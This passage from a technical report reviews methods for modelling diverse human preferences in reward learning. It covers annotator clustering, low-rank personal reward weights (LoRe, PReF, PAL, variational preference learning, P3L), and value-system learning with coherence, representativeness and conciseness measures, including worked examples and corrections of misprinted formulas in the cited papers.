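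| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy occurs between 1:1 and 2:1, so a pooled model can predict a group's choices poorly even when the group isn't tiny. At 10:1, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss.

To test the clustering, the researchers mixed 60 simulated annotators from two groups and fitted two reward models. They repeated this with three different pairs of groups, and each time the algorithm had placed every annotator in the correct group after the fourth round. This result is encouraging, but the conditions were very favourable. The groups were equally large, everyone in a group followed the same written description, and the researchers had set the number of groups in advance. Real annotators with similar priorities would differ from one another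 in many other ways.

In the last test, GPT-4 judged the trained language models against the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. For the first pair of groups, the MaxMin model won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained on a single reward from 10:1 data won 55.1% by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. With 50 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so no single difference is conclusive. But the minority did worse under the single reward in all three pairs, by 10 to 15 points.

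### Choosing the number of groups

Allowing another cluster never worsens the fit to the training data, so the fit can't show how many groups there are. In the coin-toss example, eight clusters, one for each possible pattern of three answers, would fit the data perfectly. A better test is to assign each annotator to a cluster using some of their answers and then predict the rest. If an extra cluster doesn't improve these predictions, the data give no reason to keep it.

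This test can miss small groups if it uses an overall average. Suppose an extra cluster contains 2% of the annotators and raises prediction accuracy for them from 50% to 80%. Overall accuracy rises by only 0.6 points, which could easily look like chance. The gain among the annotators who moved to the new cluster is more informative, provided they gave enough answers to measure it.

The result can also depend on the starting point. Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm may stop at a local optimum, where further rounds don't improve the fit even though a different solution fits better. A common precaution is to run the algorithm from many starting points, keep the best fit, and check whether the same annotators end up in a group together each time.

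Sometimes several solutions are equally good. Suppose passengers' attitudes to speed are unrelated to their attitudes to comfort. With two clusters, the algorithm could divide the passengers by either attitude, and both divisions would be stable. The starting point would determine which division it found, so a researcher who ran it only once could mistake that division for the only one. Four clusters, one for each combination of attitudes, would describe these passengers properly.

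### How many comparisons clustering takes

Suppose that on every question, members of one group have a 60% chance of choosing A and members of the other have a 40% chance, and that the algorithm already knows these rates. With five answers per person, it would place about 68% of people in the correct group. With 19 answers, the median in PRISM, it would place about 81% correctly, and with 67, the median in Community Alignment, about 95%. Placing people is harder with real data, because the algorithm has to learn the rates at the same time and many questions don't separate the groups.

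Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the required number of comparisons grows. They consider *m* items and *n* people in *r* clusters of equal size. People in the same cluster share the same Bradley-Terry scores, and each person compares a random selection of the pairs.

Comparing people's answers pair by pair works badly. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, and two people who each judged 50 of those pairs would usually have one or none in common. Wu and colleagues therefore summarise each person by a net-win vector, which records how often the person preferred each item minus how often they rejected it. This replaces 4,950 mostly empty entries with 100 numbers. They show that it greatly reduces the noise while keeping different clusters nearly as far apart as they are in the full records. Their algorithm then clusters people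 whose vectors are close together and fits one Bradley-Terry model to each cluster.

This recovers accurate scores for almost everyone if the number of comparisons per cluster is of the order of

$$r\,\max(m,n)\,\log m\,\log^2 n$$

If there are about as many items as people, this comes to roughly $r^2$ comparisons per person, ignoring logarithmic factors, because each cluster has only $n/r$ members to supply them. Doubling the number of clusters roughly quadruples the number of questions each person must answer. Any method needs at least one comparison per person and at least about $m$ per cluster.

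The formula describes growth but is not useful for choosing the size of a real study. With 1,000 people, 1,000 items and two clusters, the theorem's constants require about 337,000 comparisons per person, and even then the theorem only guarantees that at most about 14% of a cluster is wrong. Those constants are probably far too pessimistic.

A more serious limitation is that Wu and colleagues draw each cluster's scores independently at random, so their groups have unrelated tastes. Real groups agree about most things and differ on a few, which makes them harder to separate. The same items must also recur, because net wins mean little if nearly every option is new, as it is in conversations with chatbots.

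Wu and colleagues prove that a cluster's estimated scores stay close to the true ones even if the cluster contains a few people who don't belong there. A method that clusters people first and fits afterwards can therefore still estimate each group's preferences well when the sorting is imperfect.

### Shared reward functions with personal weights

People may not fall into distinct types at all. In the survey of 15,000 people described earlier, scores on two value dimensions had a single peak. A method can allow for this with shared reward functions and personal weights, like those in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*:

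$$r_u(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{B}w_{uk}\,\phi_k(x)$$

Here $\phi_k(x)$ is the score that the shared function *k* gives to option *x*, and $w_{uk}$ is person *u*'s weight on that function. Both come from the data. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, short for low-rank reward modeling, fit them together by minimising

$$\sum_u\frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{n\in D_u}-\log\sigma\!\left(\sum_k w_{uk}\bigl[\phi_k(x_n^{+})-\phi_k(x_n^{-})\bigr]\right)$$

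where $x_n^{+}$ is the option that the person chose and $x_n^{-}$ the one they rejected. Dividing by $|D_u|$, the number of answers the person gave, stops prolific annotators from dominating. Each person's weights are non-negative and sum to 1. For someone new, the method keeps the shared functions fixed and fits only the weights, so a few answers may be enough.

Hard clustering is the special case in which each person puts all their weight on one function. Intermediate weights differ from the membership probabilities of EM. Suppose one function scores A 4 points above B and another scores B 4 points above A. Someone who weights the two equally is indifferent, and would give the same answer twice only half the time. If someone instead has a 50% chance of belonging to each of two clusters with these functions, they have a firm preference that the algorithm hasn't yet identified, and would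 repeat their answer about 96% of the time.

Bose and colleagues tested their method on three datasets. PersonalLLM contains simulated people, each defined by weights on ten existing reward models. The second contains judgments by 40 real annotators on summaries of Reddit posts, and the third is PRISM. Lee, Kweon and colleagues later ran the same methods on these datasets in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026). The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data, given some of their answers. It uses the most diverse version of PersonalLLM and the larger training set of summaries. PAL and variational preference learning are related methods, explained below.

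| Method | PersonalLLM: Bose / Lee | Reddit summaries: Bose / Lee | PRISM: Bose / Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 86.4% / 90.5% | 64.3% / 60.4% | 61.0% / 60.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.5% / 86.9% | 62.7% / 56.7% | 58.2% / 58.8% |
| PAL | 86.5% / 89.3% | 63.8% / 60.6% | 59.0% / 60.8% |
| LoRe | 93.3% / 88.6% | 66.7% / 61.0% | 71.0% / 59.7% |

LoRe beat a single shared model by 10 points on PRISM in the original tests, but did slightly worse than the shared model in tests by Lee and colleagues. The two teams used different base models. Bose and colleagues trained one layer on top of an existing reward model, whereas Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a whole language model with 0.6 billion parameters. This may explain part of the difference, but a 10-point advantage that disappears with another base model is weak evidence that the method has learned what individuals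 want. The new people in the original PRISM test also supplied fewer than four comparisons each on average, which is very little data for setting personal weights. LoRe's success on PersonalLLM is less surprising, since the simulated people were built as weighted sums of reward functions, as the method assumes.

Lee and colleagues object that LoRe and similar methods treat weights estimated from three answers as just as certain as those estimated from three hundred. Their method gives each person a range of plausible preferences, which narrows as answers accumulate, and makes more cautious predictions when the range is wide. On PRISM, it predicted 61.6% of new people's choices, only 1.4 points more than the shared model. Its stated probabilities improved more clearly, as their average distance from the actual frequencies fell from 0.084 to 0.027.

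Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same weighted sum in a method called PReF, but allow negative weights. They warn that learning the functions and the weights together has many local optima. To find a good starting point, they arrange the answers in a table with a row for each person and a column for each comparison, then use a singular value decomposition to extract the few patterns that account for most of the variation. Without this step, the results varied much more from run to run.

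The decomposition requires many people to have answered the same questions, which PRISM lacks, so the researchers added simulated answers until each prompt had 50. On these data, with 40 answers per new person, using more than six functions added little benefit. The main patterns in the table also levelled off at about six, which suggests a way to choose the number of functions without trying every option.

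PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new person. It selects the comparison whose predicted answer could change most, given the remaining uncertainty about the person's weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. In a study with 28 volunteers, the researchers learned each person's weights from 15 answers and used them to adapt responses by the language model GPT-4o. The volunteers preferred the adapted responses 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The study didn't test whether people preferred responses adapted to them over responses adapted to someone else, so some of the gain may come from changes that nearly everyone likes.

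*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) gives each person an ideal point in a space of possible responses and predicts that they will choose the response closer to it. The ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes that everyone shares. This suits preferences for a middle amount, such as a moderately detailed answer. For someone who hasn't answered anything yet, the researchers suggest using the average of all known people. That is a reasonable first guess, but it brings back the problem of an average that resembles nobody.

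In variational preference learning, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replace the fitted weights with an encoder, a neural network that reads several comparisons by one annotator and produces a vector *z* describing that person. A reward model then scores options given *z*. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\left[\log p(y\mid x_A,x_B,z)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

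The expectation rewards the model for predicting the person's answer *y* to a choice between $x_A$ and $x_B$. The other term penalises the encoder for moving its estimate of *z* far from the prior $p(z)$. The encoder can estimate *z* for a new person without refitting.

When the answers contain little information about each person, the penalty can also lead the method to produce the same distribution for everyone, because that is the easiest way to reduce the penalty. The method then amounts to a single shared model. Kalra and colleagues observed this problem, called posterior collapse, in several of their experiments. The method may also make poor use of extra answers. In a test on simulated people by Shenfeld and colleagues, responses adapted with it won 80% of comparisons after both 10 and 20 answers, while PReF's win rate rose from 83% to 85%.

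### What personal weights leave unexplained

A learned weight has no fixed meaning, because different functions and weights can produce identical scores. Suppose that $\phi_1$ measures speed, $\phi_2$ measures comfort, and someone weights them 0.6 and 0.4. The method could also have learned the functions $\phi_1+\phi_2$ and $\phi_1-\phi_2$, with weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Both versions give every option the same score, so no comparison could show which is right, and we can't conclude that this person puts 60% of their weight on speed.

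Requiring weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1 rules out some of these alternatives but not all. If nobody weights speed above 0.7 or below 0.3, the method can replace the two functions with a 70–30 blend and a 30–70 blend. A person whose weights were 0.6 and 0.4 then has weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The constraint also prevents the method from representing anyone who dislikes what a shared function rewards. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* drops the constraint so that some annotators can put negative weight on a dimension that others favour.

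Researchers can try to name the functions afterwards. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 each function's highest- and lowest-scoring responses and asked it for a label. Some of the labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched the traits the researchers had built into their simulated people. But these were traits of style, and the researchers knew in advance what to look for. With real people, a label such as "caring" might describe what the top responses have in common without being the reason people chose them.

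Clusters are easier to describe because researchers can report each cluster's members and its ranking of the options. But a cluster's reward model doesn't explain that ranking either.

### Learning without annotator identities

Some methods don't need to know who gave each answer, even when people disagree. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) learn a set of reward functions so that, in every comparison, the share of functions that score an option higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The researchers point out that this can't recover the real groups. Kalra and colleagues designed their method, P3L, to serve individuals instead. It uses anonymous comparisons between trajectories, which are recordings of how a simulated robot or car behaved.

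P3L turns each trajectory into an embedding. For every comparison, it subtracts the embedding of the rejected trajectory from that of the preferred one. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few directions along which these differences vary most, and the method keeps both ends of each direction, since some people may want more of a quality and others less. A new person then compares some trajectories, and the method gives more weight to the directions that predict their answers well.

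The crowd's answers have little effect on these directions. Reversing an answer turns a difference *d* into −*d*, but PCA measures variation by multiplying each difference by itself, so both give the same result. The answers matter only through the average difference, which PCA subtracts first and which is close to zero in an evenly divided population. In the version without identities, the embeddings don't depend on anyone's preferences either. The directions therefore mostly describe how the recorded behaviours differ, and nearly all the information about preferences comes from the new person.

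This explains how P3L can work despite the limits on what anonymous answers reveal, but it requires that the things people care about match a few straight-line directions in the embedding space and that the recorded behaviour vary a lot along them. P3L would probably miss a concern for safety if all the recorded cars drove about equally safely. The researchers must also set the number of directions in advance, and the new person has to answer 15 to 250 questions, depending on the task.

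Kalra and colleagues also tested a version that uses the annotators' identities. It trains the embeddings to place trajectories preferred by the same annotator close together and those preferred by different annotators far apart. In the tests, each simulated person cared about a single objective, such as driving fast or opening the microwave. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a new person's choices.

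| Task | One model for everyone | Variational preference learning, with identities | P3L with identities | P3L without identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 70.2% | 66.7% | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| Reaching for one of four targets | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Moving a humanoid body | 76.3% | 74.9% | 88.3% | 77.9% |
| Kitchen with two tasks | 50.0% | 50.4% | 100.0% | 90.4% |
| Kitchen with three tasks | 53.2% | 51.4% | 84.1% | 82.7% |
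| Kitchen with four tasks | 55.3% | 51.7% | 78.4% | 72.2% |

Without annotator identities, P3L beat variational preference learning on every task, but variational preference learning is a weak baseline because it did no better than a single shared model on most of them. Comparing P3L with and without identities is more informative. Identities improved predictions on every task except reaching, where the difference was negligible. For the humanoid body, P3L without identities was barely better than a single shared model.

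The researchers also tested P3L on people whose objectives no one in the training data shared. Without identities, it predicted 94% of their choices on the reaching task and 78% on the highway task, almost the same as for familiar objectives. We would expect this if the directions describe behaviours rather than the particular people in the training data.

Identities mattered far more when the researchers used the learned rewards to train the robot. In the kitchen with two tasks, the robot did what the person wanted 83% of the time with identities and 33% without. With four tasks, the figures were 66% and 5%, and variational preference learning reached 10%. The version without identities had predicted 72% of choices in that four-task kitchen, so a reward model can predict most choices correctly and still produce a robot that rarely does what the person wants.

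## Learning what values mean and how much each group cares about them

The methods described so far can predict people's choices without linking any score to a named value. A 2025 method by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead starts with a list of named values. It learns one grounding for the whole society and separate value weights for each cluster of annotators. Like MaxMin-RLHF, it alternates between sorting people into clusters and refitting the clusters' models.

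### What annotators have to answer

Researchers choose the values in advance. Each annotator then compares options on individual values, for example by saying which of two trains is more comfortable regardless of cost, and also says which option they prefer overall.

The single-value comparisons help tie each score to the value it is named after. As the previous section showed, a method can replace separate functions for speed and comfort with two blends of them without changing anyone's total score. Answers about speed alone rule out many of these blends, because a blend may rank a slow, comfortable train above a faster, cramped one.

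With three values, collecting this information takes four answers per pair of trains instead of one, so a passenger who compares nine pairs has to answer 36 questions. Earlier methods were more demanding, because people had to score how well every possible decision served every value. For the Swiss rail data, the researchers avoided the extra questions by deriving the single-value answers from each train's travel time, price, number of changes and frequency. Coherence in that study therefore measures agreement with the researchers' definitions of the values, which passengers may not share.

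### The formal definitions

A grounding ranks all the options on each value, with ties allowed. A grounding function gives scores that reproduce those rankings:

$$G(x)=\bigl(g_1(x),\dots,g_m(x)\bigr)$$

Here $g_k(x)$ is the score of option *x* on value *k*, and one option scores higher than another exactly when it serves that value better. Many functions can express the same grounding, since scores of 1, 2 and 3 rank three trains in the same order as 1, 2 and 300.

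A linear value system ranks options by a weighted sum of these scores. For cluster *c*, the total is

$$r_c(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}w_{ck}\,g_k(x),\qquad w_{ck}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_{ck}=1$$

In principle, people could combine values in any way, but the researchers use weighted sums because they are easy to interpret. A weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one value make up for any loss on another. It can't directly express a rule such as "never more than two changes", although the grounding can approximate one if comfort scores drop sharply after the second change. That drop would apply to every cluster, because they all share the grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also describe work that represents a value system by an order of importance, without weights.

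A function β assigns each annotator *u* in the society to one of *L* value systems, where *L* can be anything from 1 to the number of annotators.

### Coherence, representativeness and conciseness

Three measures show how good a learned value system of a society is. All of them count disagreements, using

$$\delta(p,y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p \text{ and } y \text{ are both above, both below or both equal to } \tfrac12\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

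where *p* is the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing the first option and *y* is the recorded answer, coded as 1, 0 or, for a tie, 0.5. A prediction of 51% counts as fully correct if the annotator chose the first option, and a prediction of 49% as fully wrong. An annotator's tie counts as correct only if *p* is exactly one half. A neural network will almost never produce that value, so a dataset with many ties limits how high the measures can go.

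Coherence is the share of annotators' judgments about single values that the grounding reproduces. For value *k*, it is

$$\text{Coh}_k=1-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\frac{1}{|D_u^k|}\sum_{n\in D_u^k}\delta\bigl(p_k(n),y_n\bigr)$$

Here *U* is the set of annotators, $D_u^k$ contains annotator *u*'s comparisons on value *k*, and $p_k(n)$ is the probability computed from the scores $g_k$ for comparison *n*. The coherence of the whole grounding is the average coherence across the values.

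Representativeness is the same calculation for overall comparisons, with each annotator's assigned value system making the predictions:

$$\text{Rep}=1-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{n\in D_u}\delta\bigl(p_{\beta(u)}(n),y_n\bigr)$$

Both measures average within each person first, so someone who answers 100 questions counts no more than someone who answers nine.

Conciseness compares the learned value systems with one another and takes the most similar pair:

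$$\text{Con}=\min_{c\ne c'}\;\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{n\in D_u}\delta\bigl(p_c(n),p_{c'}(n)\bigr)$$

The minimum runs only over clusters that have members.

For example, we can add two trains to P and Q from the start of the report. Train R is a good compromise, and train S is worse than R on both values.

| Train | Speed | Low cost | Total for speed cluster (0.7, 0.3) | Total for thrift cluster (0.2, 0.8) |
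|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| S | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Ana, Ben and Carla each compare P with Q, P with R, Q with R, and R with S. Ana belongs to the speed cluster, and Ben and Carla belong to the thrift cluster.

- All three agree with the speed scores. On cost, Carla has a discount card that makes S cheaper than R for her, so the grounding gets one of her four answers wrong. Coherence is 1 for speed and 11/12 for low cost, which averages 0.96.
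- The assigned value systems reproduce all of Ana's and Ben's overall choices. Carla prefers R to Q, which the thrift cluster ranks the other way round, so representativeness is 11/12, or 0.92.
- The two clusters disagree about every pair except R and S, so conciseness is 0.75.

"Conciseness" is a misleading name, because it measures the separation between clusters rather than their number. Two clusters that always give the same answers have a conciseness of 0, while five distinct ones can score well above that. The measure favors fewer clusters only indirectly. Adding a cluster without changing the existing value systems can lower the minimum separation but never raise it, so aiming for high conciseness tends to produce fewer clusters. The highest possible conciseness also depends on the number of clusters. Two clusters can disagree about everything, but at least two of any three must agree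 on each comparison without ties, so the conciseness of three clusters can't exceed two thirds.

The choice of questions also affects conciseness. R ranks above S under every value system, because R is better on both values. A dataset with many such pairs has low conciseness, no matter how much the annotators' priorities differ.

### Trading fit against separation

To compare solutions, the researchers divide conciseness by the share of choices that a solution gets wrong:

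$$\text{Score}=\frac{\text{Con}}{1-\text{Rep}}$$

In the example, this is 0.75 divided by 0.083, or 9. The score adapts the Dunn index, a 1974 measure that divides the distance between the closest clusters by the width of the widest one. The usual version measures distances between individual members, which is impossible if they judged different options. For example, no two of the Swiss passengers compared the same pair of trips. But a value system can rank any pair, so the researchers compare each annotator with a value system, and value systems with each other.

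Halving the errors raises the ratio as much as doubling the conciseness. A solution with 85% representativeness and a conciseness of 0.4 scores 2.67, as does one with 70% and 0.8. Many people would prefer the first, since it describes annotators much better.

The ratio also behaves oddly at the extremes. If two value systems always agree, the score is 0 even when the fit is excellent. Now suppose Carla gets her own cluster, with weights of 0.46 on speed and 0.54 on low cost, which reproduce all her choices. Conciseness falls to 0.25, since she now differs from Ben on only one pair, but the errors fall to zero and the score becomes infinite. The highest-scoring solution then gives each person a separate value system, which clustering was supposed to avoid. A perfect fit is unlikely with noisy real data, but the ratio still doesn't reliably favour a short description.

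Conciseness is undefined for a single cluster, so the score can't show whether a society needs more than one value system. The researchers judge a single cluster by representativeness alone.

In a 2026 follow-up, which extends the method to sequences of actions, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead minimise

$$\frac{1-\text{Rep}}{1+\text{Con}}$$

The denominator always lies between 1 and 2, so even perfect separation improves the score no more than halving the errors would. The formula therefore gives priority to representativeness, as the researchers intended, and a conciseness of 0 no longer ruins a solution. The formula still favours Carla's separate cluster. Both formulas are heuristics, and the researchers acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their trade-off needs more experimental support.

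### The two-level problem

The method should maximise the score, but only with groundings that match people's judgments about single values as well as possible:

$$\max_{G,\,W,\,L,\,\beta}\;\frac{\text{Con}}{1-\text{Rep}}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad G\in\arg\max_{G'}\,\text{Coh}(G')$$

The lower level determines which groundings are allowed. The upper level then selects from them and sets the weights *W*, the number of clusters and the assignment. The printed version doesn't list *G* among the upper-level variables, but the researchers' argument for learning everything jointly requires it to be one.

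Coherence comes first because the scores could otherwise lose their meaning. A "comfort" score that actually tracked price might predict choices better, but its weight would no longer show how much anyone cares about comfort.

Maximum coherence can be below 1. If a tenth of the annotators reverse every judgment about comfort, the best shared grounding has a coherence of 0.9 for that value, and those annotators' choices are interpreted using a meaning of comfort they reject. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give medicine as an example of a domain with a near-consensus on what values mean.

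### Why learning the meanings first can fail

It would be simpler to fit the grounding to the single-value comparisons, freeze it, and then fit the weights. The 2025 paper shows with a small counterexample why this can go wrong. An annotator ranks three options A > C > B on the first value and B > C > A on the second. Overall, the annotator ranks them A > B > C. Two groundings agree with every single-value judgment:

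| Option | First grounding | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Second grounding | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.60 | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.40 | (0, 1) | 0.40 |
| C | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.30 | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.46 |

With the first grounding, the weights 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the overall ranking. With the second, no weights do. For A to beat B, $w_1$ must be larger than $w_2$. For B to beat C,

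$$w_2>0.3\,w_1+0.7\,w_2$$

which simplifies to $w_2>w_1$, a contradiction. Both groundings have a coherence of 1, so a method that fits the meanings first has no reason to avoid the second one. Once it has frozen that grounding, it can't recover.

In the second grounding, C can never come last because it lies on the straight line between A and B, so its total is always between theirs. More generally, if C has scores (*a*, *b*), it can come last only if *a* + *b* is less than 1. The overall ranking therefore contains information about the grounding that the single-value comparisons lack, namely how good a compromise C is.

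The same reasoning shows a limit of a shared grounding. C can come first only if *a* + *b* is greater than 1. If one annotator likes the compromise best and another likes it least, no shared scores can fit both of them, even if they agree on every single-value ranking. Separate weights don't help, because the two annotators disagree about how much of each value the compromise provides. A method that assumes a shared grounding must misrepresent at least one of them, and the coherence score would not show the problem.

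The failure also occurs in practice. On the Swiss rail data, learning the meanings first and then one set of weights reproduced 75.0% of passengers' choices, while learning both together reproduced 80.7%.

Joint learning leaves the weights less certain than they may appear. Any weight between 0.5 and 0.7 on the first value reproduces the annotator's ranking when C is at (0.3, 0.3), and the range widens to between 0.5 and 0.9 when C is at (0.1, 0.1). The weights also depend on the units, as in the earlier car-trip example, and none of the three measures can show which units are right.

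Comparisons between clusters are more robust because the clusters share a grounding. Suppose one cluster gives two values weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The ratios of the first weight to the second are 1.5 and 0.25, so the first cluster cares six times as much about the first value, relative to the second value, as the other cluster does. If the method doubles all scores on the second value and adjusts the weights to keep every ranking the same, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25 for the first cluster and 0.33 and 0.67 for the other. The ratios are now 3 and 0.5, and the first is still six times the second. A change of units therefore changes the weights, but not which group cares more about a value such as speed relative to another value.

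### Assigning annotators and fitting the scores

The algorithm uses neural networks for the grounding. For the Swiss trains, each value has its own small network, which turns a route's travel time, cost, number of changes and frequency into a score. Each cluster has one adjustable number $\omega_{ck}$ per value, and a softmax converts these numbers into weights:

$$w_{ck}=\frac{e^{\omega_{ck}}}{\sum_l e^{\omega_{cl}}}$$

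For example, the numbers 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The conversion keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so no further rule is needed to ensure this.

The algorithm assigns annotators to clusters using only their overall choices. It refits the models by gradient descent, repeatedly making small changes to the networks and weights to lower a loss.

There are two kinds of loss. The grounding loss $L_k$ is the average cross-entropy on the single-value comparisons for value *k*. The value system loss is

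$$L_{VS}=L_{\text{rep}}-L_{\text{sep}}$$

where $L_{\text{rep}}$ is the average cross-entropy on overall comparisons, with each annotator's own cluster making the predictions. It stands in for representativeness. $L_{\text{sep}}$ measures how far apart the two most similar clusters are, so subtracting it rewards separation. The weights depend only on the value system loss, but the grounding networks depend on both kinds. People's overall choices can therefore move option C from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.3, 0.3), which a method with a frozen grounding could not do.

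The 2025 paper misprints the cross-entropy loss as

$$-y\log p-(1-y)\log p$$

These terms add up to −log *p* whatever *y* is, so the loss wouldn't depend on the annotators' answers, and minimizing it would train the model always to prefer the first option. The second logarithm should contain 1 − *p*, as in the loss at the start of the report. The 2026 follow-up repeats the misprint. The experiments must have used the correct form, because a model trained with the misprinted loss couldn't have reached the coherence of 1 that the researchers report for the training data.

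### Pushing clusters apart

The algorithm can't maximise conciseness directly. Conciseness counts disagreements, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves that count the same, so gradient descent gets no indication of which way to go. $L_{\text{sep}}$ uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, which changes smoothly. For two clusters that choose the first option with probabilities *p* and *q*, it is

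$$\text{JS}(p,q)=H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

where $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of a choice with probability *p*. The divergence is 0 when the clusters make the same prediction and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when each is certain of the opposite choice. The algorithm averages it over the comparisons for each pair of clusters and uses the smallest average.

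This substitute doesn't always match conciseness. Two clusters that choose the first option with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 both prefer it, so they add nothing to conciseness, but their divergence is 0.063. Clusters with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 disagree, yet their divergence is 0.020. The algorithm can therefore increase $L_{\text{sep}}$ by making one cluster more confident, without creating disagreement.

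The push can also distort what the algorithm learns. Suppose there are two equally large clusters and one kind of comparison. Members of the first cluster choose option A 80% of the time, and members of the second 60%. If the model can set the two probabilities freely, minimising $L_{\text{rep}}$ alone gives the correct 80% and 60%, but minimising $L_{\text{rep}}-L_{\text{sep}}$ gives about 93% and 32%. The second cluster's value system would then rank B above A, although its members mostly choose A.

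Other parts of the algorithm limit this effect. The next assignment step would move most of those members to the first cluster, and the shared grounding prevents the model from setting each probability freely. Still, the calculation is a reason for caution when a learned value system puts nearly all its weight on one value, because such weights may partly come from the push.

The 2026 follow-up adds up the divergences between all pairs of clusters instead of using only the smallest. This is meant to smooth the optimisation, since the closest pair can change from one step to the next. But the formula doesn't divide by the number of pairs, so the push to separate clusters grows as clusters are added. Going from two clusters to five raises the number of pairs from one to ten.

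### Putting coherence first

To give coherence priority, the algorithm attaches a multiplier $\lambda_k$ to each value, which sets the price of errors about that value's meaning. The combined objective should be

$$\min_{\theta,\omega}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; L_{VS}+\sum_k\lambda_k L_k$$

where θ stands for the parameters of the grounding networks. The algorithm alternates between lowering this total through the networks and weights and raising the multipliers where errors persist.

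The 2025 paper has a minus sign before the multipliers, which can't be right. Minimising the total would then favour larger errors about single values, and maximising over λ would set every multiplier to zero. The follow-up's equation has the same minus sign, but its algorithm adds the two losses, which agrees with the explanation in both papers.

In the 2025 experiments, the multipliers start at 0.01, so errors about meanings hardly matter at first. Each update increases a value's multiplier by 0.005 times that value's loss. If the loss stays at 0.5, the multiplier reaches 1 after about 400 updates, and errors about the value's meaning then count as much as errors about overall choices.

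The grounding loss never reaches zero, the point at which the multipliers would in theory stop rising. Even if annotators agree completely, the cross-entropy only approaches zero as the gaps between scores grow without limit. The loss on a tie is always at least 0.69, and annotators who contradict each other make a zero loss impossible. The algorithm therefore records the highest coherence reached so far for each value. It raises a value's multiplier only while coherence is below that record, and otherwise lets the multiplier decay slowly.

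The record only estimates the best achievable coherence. If the networks never find a good grounding for comfort, the record stays low and the algorithm stops optimizing for a better one. The follow-up trains on small batches of comparisons, and one batch could set the record too high by chance, so the follow-up moves the record only 1% of the way towards each new maximum.

When the researchers disabled this mechanism by keeping all multipliers at 0.01, the model improved its predictions by changing what "time efficiency" meant. A single value system reproduced 89.5% of the Swiss passengers' choices instead of 80.7%, but coherence for time efficiency fell from 100% to 64%.

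The follow-up also trains on softened answers, coding a clear choice as 0.9 or 0.1 instead of 1 or 0. The ideal prediction is then 90%, which corresponds to a lead of 2.2 points, and widening the gap further increases the loss. This gives the scores a more definite scale, but that scale depends on the researchers' choice of 0.9.

### Searching for better clusters

Alternating between assignment and refitting can get stuck in a poor solution, as the previous section explained. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore add an outer search modelled on biological evolution. It keeps a small memory of complete solutions, each with its own grounding, weights and assignment. With at most three clusters, the memory holds five solutions and the search runs for 200 rounds. Each round has four steps:

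1. Select a solution from the memory. The search ranks solutions by their ratio of conciseness to errors, then by coherence, and picks higher-ranked ones more often.
2. Sometimes mutate the solution. A mutation either removes a cluster and scatters its members at random, or adds one and moves each annotator into it with a probability of 10%. It also adds random noise to the networks and weights, with more noise for worse solutions.
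3. Improve the solution with a few cycles of assignment and refitting.
4. Store the result. It replaces a stored solution if it Pareto-dominates it, which means it is at least as good on coherence, representativeness, conciseness and number of clusters, and better on at least one.

After a selection, the algorithm refits before it reassigns anyone, so that a new cluster can adapt to its random members. If reassignment came first, most of them would probably return to their old clusters at once. The chance of a mutation starts at 20% with three clusters and falls as the search proceeds, so the search shifts from exploring to refining.

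The selection step puts the ratio ahead of coherence, reversing the order in the two-level problem. The researchers chose this order because the multipliers can repair poor coherence in any solution, whereas good separation is harder to reach by small adjustments and depends more on finding the right starting point.

When the memory is full, the search deletes a solution. To choose which one, it considers first which has the most clusters, then which assignments duplicate others, and only later coherence and the ratio. It never deletes the solution with the best coherence or the one with the best ratio. This rule favours small numbers of clusters, but the assignment step counteracts it by placing annotators in the clusters that fit them best, without considering separation. On the training data, the final solution always used as many clusters as the researchers allowed, so in practice the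 researchers choose the number afterwards by comparing runs with different limits.

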